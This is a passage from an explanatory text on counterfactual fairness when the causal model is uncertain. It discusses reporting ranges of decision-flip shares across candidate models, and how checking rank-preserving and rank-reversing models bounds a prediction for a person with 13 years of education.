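An auditor could report the largest difference under each model separately. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two other useful figures: the share of negative decisions that would become positive in the other world, and the share of positive decisions that would become negative. In the first example, if the decision follows the test result, the first share for people with A = 1 ranges from 17 to 83 percent and the second from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the link. Reporting a single value for either share would hide the choice of link behind it.

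If the true model is missing from the list, the guarantee can fail. A reviewer of the article for the NIPS conference asked where the list would come from, since each model needs complete equations and noise distributions, and methods for learning causal graphs do not supply these. Adding more additive models would not help, since they all preserve ranks.

Checking a list of models can give some protection even when the true model is not on the list. Suppose the office lists rank preservation and rank reversal, and its prediction rises with education within each group. If the prediction for the person with 13 years of education is within ε of the predictions for people with A = 0 at both 12 and 16 years, it is also within ε of the prediction for every value in between. The office would then be treating her nearly equally if she would really have had 14 years, although neither model predicts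 14. This is not guaranteed if she would have had 19 years.
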